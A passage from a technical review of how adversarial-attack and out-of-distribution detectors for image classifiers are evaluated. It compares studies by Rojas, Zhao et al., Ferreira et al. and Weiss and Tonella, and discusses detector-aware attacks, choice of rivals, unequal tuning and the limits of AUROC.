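Defences that make the classifier itself harder to fool had a similar gap. Against a classifier trained to resist attacks, the attacker obtained the desired label for 23% of altered CIFAR-10 images but 88% of altered noise images. Sehwag and colleagues found that adding a small number of altered OOD images to the training set improved resistance, even against images from OOD sources left out of training. Lorenz and colleagues cite a later method that significantly outperformed earlier ones on such inputs,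 but they still consider a comprehensive defence out of reach.

### Detector-aware tests on four datasets

Rojas's master's thesis, *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (2025), compared a new detector with three established ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a dataset of house numbers. The new detector uses small "student" networks trained to reproduce the classifier's features on normal images. It flags an image if the students' features differ too much from the classifier's or from each other's.

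Against PGD attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector, the new detector had a small lead over Mahalanobis on MNIST and house numbers, but Mahalanobis was clearly the best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A fourth detector, ACGAN, caught small changes very well but got worse as the changes grew.

Rojas then ran detector-aware attacks against the same detectors.

| Dataset | Result of the detector-aware attacks |
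|---|---|
| MNIST | Failed against all four detectors |
| House numbers | Succeeded about 20% of the time against the new detector, and almost always against the other three |
| CIFAR-10 | Usually succeeded against all four detectors |
| ImageNet | Usually succeeded against all three detectors tested |

According to the abstract, the new detector was the only one to remain robust on two of the four datasets. This is true of the house numbers, but on MNIST the other three detectors also remained robust. The attacks used only 20 steps and no restarts, and Rojas concedes that a longer search might succeed more often. Carlini and Wagner's failed first attempt on the dropout detector is a good reason to take that possibility seriously.

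If Rojas had used only MNIST and CIFAR-10, the detector-aware test would have shown no clear difference among the four detectors, because all of them resisted the attack on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10. The new detector's one large advantage appeared on the house-number dataset.

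## What comparison with several detectors adds

Two-dataset studies often compare a new detector with several existing ones. This comparison can support the claims that the new detector works well and that it works better than the others, either of which can be true without the other.

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) compared three detectors on a classifier for German traffic signs, with Belgian signs as the abnormal images. The detectors had Matthews correlation coefficients of 0.23, 0.03 and 0.01, where 1 means the detector is always right and 0 is the score for random flagging. The best detector clearly beat the others, but it also flagged 61% of the normal signs, which is too many for practical use.

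A study can also test several detectors without ranking them. Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors to see whether each could withstand an informed attacker, but they didn't compare the detectors' performance, as Aldahdooh and colleagues point out.

### What rivals on the same two datasets can show

Suppose a new detector has an AUROC of 97% on MNIST and 90% on CIFAR-10. If the softmax baseline gets 96% and 89%, the task was easy and the new detector adds little. If the baseline gets 70% and 65%, the task was hard for a simple method, and the new detector uses information that softmax confidence misses.

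Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 don't show how well a detector would work on a hospital's chest X-rays. Comparing the detector with ten others instead of one doesn't change this, because the study still uses only two datasets.

Comparing several detectors can help show whether a dataset is representative only if somebody has also run those detectors on other datasets. KNN came first on CIFAR-10 but 15th on ImageNet-1K, which is good evidence that CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to ImageNet-1K. A study limited to CIFAR-10 could not have produced that evidence.

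A comparison can also show whether a gain comes from the new idea, if one of the other detectors differs from the new one only in that idea. A paper that introduces both a new score and a new way of training the classifier also needs to include a test of the old score on the new classifier.

### How authors choose the rivals

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, proposed detecting attacked images by attacking them again. (A different team developed the uniform framework for anomaly detection.) An attacked image often lies just past the boundary between two classes, so a second attack can change its label in a few steps, while a normal image usually takes more. The detector attacks every image it receives and flags those whose labels change in few steps.

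The study used three datasets, five pretrained networks and four competing detectors. Kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality, which examines how an image's neighbours are spread around it, came from artificial intelligence research. The other two, mMutant and Dissector, came from software engineering. The study ran all four with their authors' code and settings.

For each network, the table compares the best competing detector with the version of the new detector that uses the basic iterative method (BIM). The ranges show how results vary across attacks.

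| Dataset | Rivals tested | New detector's AUROC | Best rival's AUROC | Attacks on which the new detector won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first network | Kernel density, local dimensionality | 99–100% | 92–99% | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10, first network | Kernel density, local dimensionality | 71–99.8% | 79–98% | 3 of 4 |
| MNIST, second network | mMutant | 99–99.8% | 96–99% | 5 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10, second network | mMutant | 90–99% | 86–97% | 4 of 4 |
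| ImageNet | Dissector | 97–98% | 96–99% | 3 of 4 |

An AUROC of 99% on MNIST is less impressive given that the rivals often came close to it. The table also shows that no rival ran on all three datasets, because Dissector's released code supported only ImageNet and the other three supported only MNIST and CIFAR-10. The ImageNet results therefore can't show whether the lead over mMutant would last on larger images.

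Zhao and colleagues justify their choice of kernel density on the grounds that it was the most effective on MNIST of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested. But it failed on CIFAR-10 in the same tests, so it was a strong choice for only one of the two datasets.

The comparison leaves out the softmax baseline, which seems an obvious one to include. Images just past a class boundary tend to get low confidence, and computing that confidence takes one pass through the network instead of a whole attack. The baseline might have detected these attacks nearly as well.

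Ferreira and colleagues chose their three detectors for variety. One examines the input image, one examines values inside the network, and one, ODIN, examines the output. They also note that each had beaten other methods in its original paper. Their selection covers more approaches than three detectors of the same type would, but one example can't represent a whole type, so a poor result for ODIN is weak evidence against other detectors that use the classifier's output.

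### A missing rival

Leaving one alternative out of a comparison can matter a lot. Bhagoji and colleagues built a defence that discards most of an image's principal components. It made a small network nearly three times harder to fool, but an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was even harder to fool. The defence isn't a detector, but the same reasoning applies to detectors.

The small network does better with the defence than without it, so discarding components helps that network. Someone choosing a classifier also needs to know whether the defended network is better than one they could have used anyway, and only the comparison with the convolutional network shows that.

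Carlini and Wagner tried the idea on a convolutional network, where it didn't help. This ruled out the possibility that the idea was sound and only the original network was weak.

Simple detectors are still useful comparisons in newer work. Lee and Kang's VarRatio, for example, has a high average AUROC even though it requires no fitting. A paper that compares a new detector only with other complicated ones could easily miss a result like this.

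### How a comparison can mislead

Researchers usually know their own detector better than they know the others in a comparison, and they may spend weeks tuning it but run the others only once. Using the settings from each of the other detectors' original papers is a reasonable precaution, but those settings may suit a different network. Searching for new settings is fairer if every detector gets the same number of trials.

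Reimplementing a competing detector from its description carries a similar risk. Carlini and Wagner found no released code for seven of the ten defences they studied, even after contacting the authors. For several of these, they first confirmed that their version could detect the weak attacks, as the original papers had reported. This made it less likely that a low score against a stronger attack came from a mistake in the reimplementation.

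Tuning a detector on the test data can make it look better than an equally good competitor. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that are all equally good, and chance moves each measured AUROC by about 1 point (one standard deviation). The best of the 20 will look about 1.9 points better than it really is, on average, while a competitor tested with only one setting gets no such advantage.

Testing several versions of the new detector has a similar effect. If four versions and one rival are equally good and their errors are unrelated, one of the four will come first 80% of the time. Zhao and colleagues tested four versions of their detector. The BIM version beat the best rival in 19 of the 21 comparisons, but the version that sees only the classifier's labels did so in 7. Picking the best version separately for each attack gives 20 wins, more than any single version achieved.

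A comparison may also use a competing detector in a setting it wasn't designed for. ODIN's inventors calibrated it with OOD images, whereas Ferreira and colleagues tuned all three detectors on normal images alone. They argue that this is more realistic, but with the resulting threshold, ODIN flagged 99% of the normal German signs in the test with Belgian signs. The Matthews coefficient depends on the threshold, so this result doesn't show whether ODIN's scores ranked the images badly or the threshold was badly set.

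The base network can matter more than the choice of detector. Against the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, the BIM version of *Attack as Defense* had an AUROC of 71% on the first network and 90% on the second. mMutant had 86% on the second network, so it was worse than *Attack as Defense* on the same network, but it would look much better if its 86% were compared with the 71% from the first.

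Zhao and colleagues attribute the 71% to the first network's low accuracy, 80.3%. A weak classifier makes normal images easy to attack too, which removes the difference that their detector relies on. They estimated how much an image has to change before the network labels it differently. On MNIST, normal images could withstand changes 33 times as large as attacked images could, but on this CIFAR-10 network the ratio was only 1.4. This explains the low score, but not why the detector did worse than local intrinsic dimensionality, which reached 79% on the same network.

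### When the AUROC favours the wrong detector

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. AUROC also includes performance at thresholds that produce too many false alarms to be usable.

Consider two invented detectors:

- Detector A gives 60% of attacked images a higher score than any normal image. It can't tell the other 40% from normal images at all.
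- Detector B gives every attacked image a higher score than 90% of normal images, but a lower score than the remaining 10%.

A's AUROC is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%. B's is 90%, because an attacked image scores higher than a random normal one 90% of the time.

If each threshold is set so that the detector wrongly flags 1% of normal images, A catches 60.4% of attacked images, which is the 60% that stand out plus 1% of the other 40%. B catches none, because its threshold lies among the scores of the top 10% of normal images, and every attacked image scores below those.

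| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 80% | 90% |
| Attacked images caught at a 1% false positive rate | 60.4% | 0% |
| Attacked images caught at a 10% false positive rate | 64% | 100% |

Whether detector A or B is better depends on how many false alarms the user can accept. On 10,000 normal images, A catches most of the attacks with 100 false alarms, while B catches none with fewer than 1,000. B has the higher AUROC, so readers of a study that reports only AUROCs would choose B however many false alarms they can accept.

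*Attack as Defense* includes one comparison at matched false positive rates, with thresholds set so that its detector accepted at least as many normal images as mMutant did. On CIFAR-10, the BIM version of the new detector caught 93% of attacked images and mMutant caught 91%, but mMutant wrongly flagged 26% of normal images, and the new detector could have flagged nearly as many. The new detector clearly needed less computation, running the network an average of 65 times for each normal image, compared with 376 for mMutant.

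### Uncertainty-based detectors on four datasets

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, compared detectors that flag an image when the classifier seems unsure of its answer. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, European traffic signs and ImageNet, with both ordinary and corrupted test images. A flag counted as correct if the classifier was wrong. They obtained the uncertainty from four kinds of network:

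- An ordinary single network.
- MC-Dropout, which runs one network many times with different neurons switched off.
- An ensemble of 50 separately trained networks.
- Flipout, which replaces the network's fixed weights with random ones drawn from learned distributions.

Each kind allows several scores, such as the largest softmax probability or the share of runs that disagree with the final answer, for a total of 15 detectors. Weiss and Tonella used normal images to set the thresholds for false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

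Their main measure, the S₁ score, is the harmonic mean of the share of images the detector accepts and the classifier's accuracy on those images. The table gives average ranks for five of the detectors, where 1 is best and 15 is worst.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, share of disagreeing networks | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 11.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
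| Single network, softmax | 4.7 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| MC-Dropout, mutual information | 5.0 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Flipout, share of disagreeing runs | 9.8 | 12.3 | 14.3 | 12.2 |

Mutual information measures how much the predicted probabilities differ across separate runs. ImageNet is absent because the study used pretrained networks for it, which ruled out ensembles and Flipout.

No detector was best everywhere, but an ensemble that counts disagreeing networks did well on all three datasets. Weiss and Tonella report that the single network outperformed MC-Dropout, despite having less theory behind it. That lead is small and reverses on CIFAR-10. Ranks also obscure how close the detectors were. On CIFAR-10, the S₁ scores of the single-network and MC-Dropout detectors differed by only about 0.01 at the 1% and 10% settings.

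Some of the ensemble's lead comes from better classification. At the 10% setting, the softmax detector and the best ensemble detectors each accepted 83% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The ensemble was right on 94% of those it accepted and the single network on 89%. But before any images were rejected, the ensemble's accuracy was already 86%, compared with 82% for the single network. This difference matters when comparing uncertainty scores, but not when choosing a complete system.

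Flipout's poor results illustrate unequal tuning. Weiss and Tonella took existing networks, swapped in Flipout layers and left the other settings as they were. On traffic signs, their first attempts reached only 6% accuracy, but they reported a later run that trained successfully. They warn that their results show only that this way of building Flipout is a bad idea, not that Flipout is worse in general.

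They condensed their findings into eleven guidelines. If enough computing power is available, they recommend an ensemble, and about 20 networks are usually enough. If less is available, they recommend MC-Dropout or a single network. Their first guideline is to use a detector in any case, because it is "always effective".

This is true of accuracy on the accepted images. On corrupted MNIST digits, the softmax detector at the 10% setting raised it from 76% to 96%, though it accepted only 49% of them. But the S₁ score also counts rejected images, and a system with no detector has an S₁ score too. It accepts everything, so with an accuracy of 76% its score is

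2 × 0.76 × 1 / (0.76 + 1) = 0.86.

The softmax detector scored 0.83 at the 1% setting and 0.65 at the 10% setting. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the score is 0.90 without a detector, and 0.90 and 0.86 with one at those two settings. By the study's main measure, then, leaving the detector out would often have been at least as good. Weiss and Tonella do provide a version of the score that gives accuracy more weight, which makes sense where a wrong answer is much worse than a rejected one.

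Ferreira and colleagues also tested the classifier alone, and it did better on normal images than it did with any of their three detectors. On German traffic signs, its Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a detector, because the detectors rejected many correct answers.

The last of the eleven guidelines is to keep monitoring and adjusting the detector once it is in use. Weiss and Tonella especially emphasize this one because no study can fully cover conditions that nobody has seen yet. Following it requires someone to check the labels of at least a sample of the accepted images to find the errors that the detector missed.
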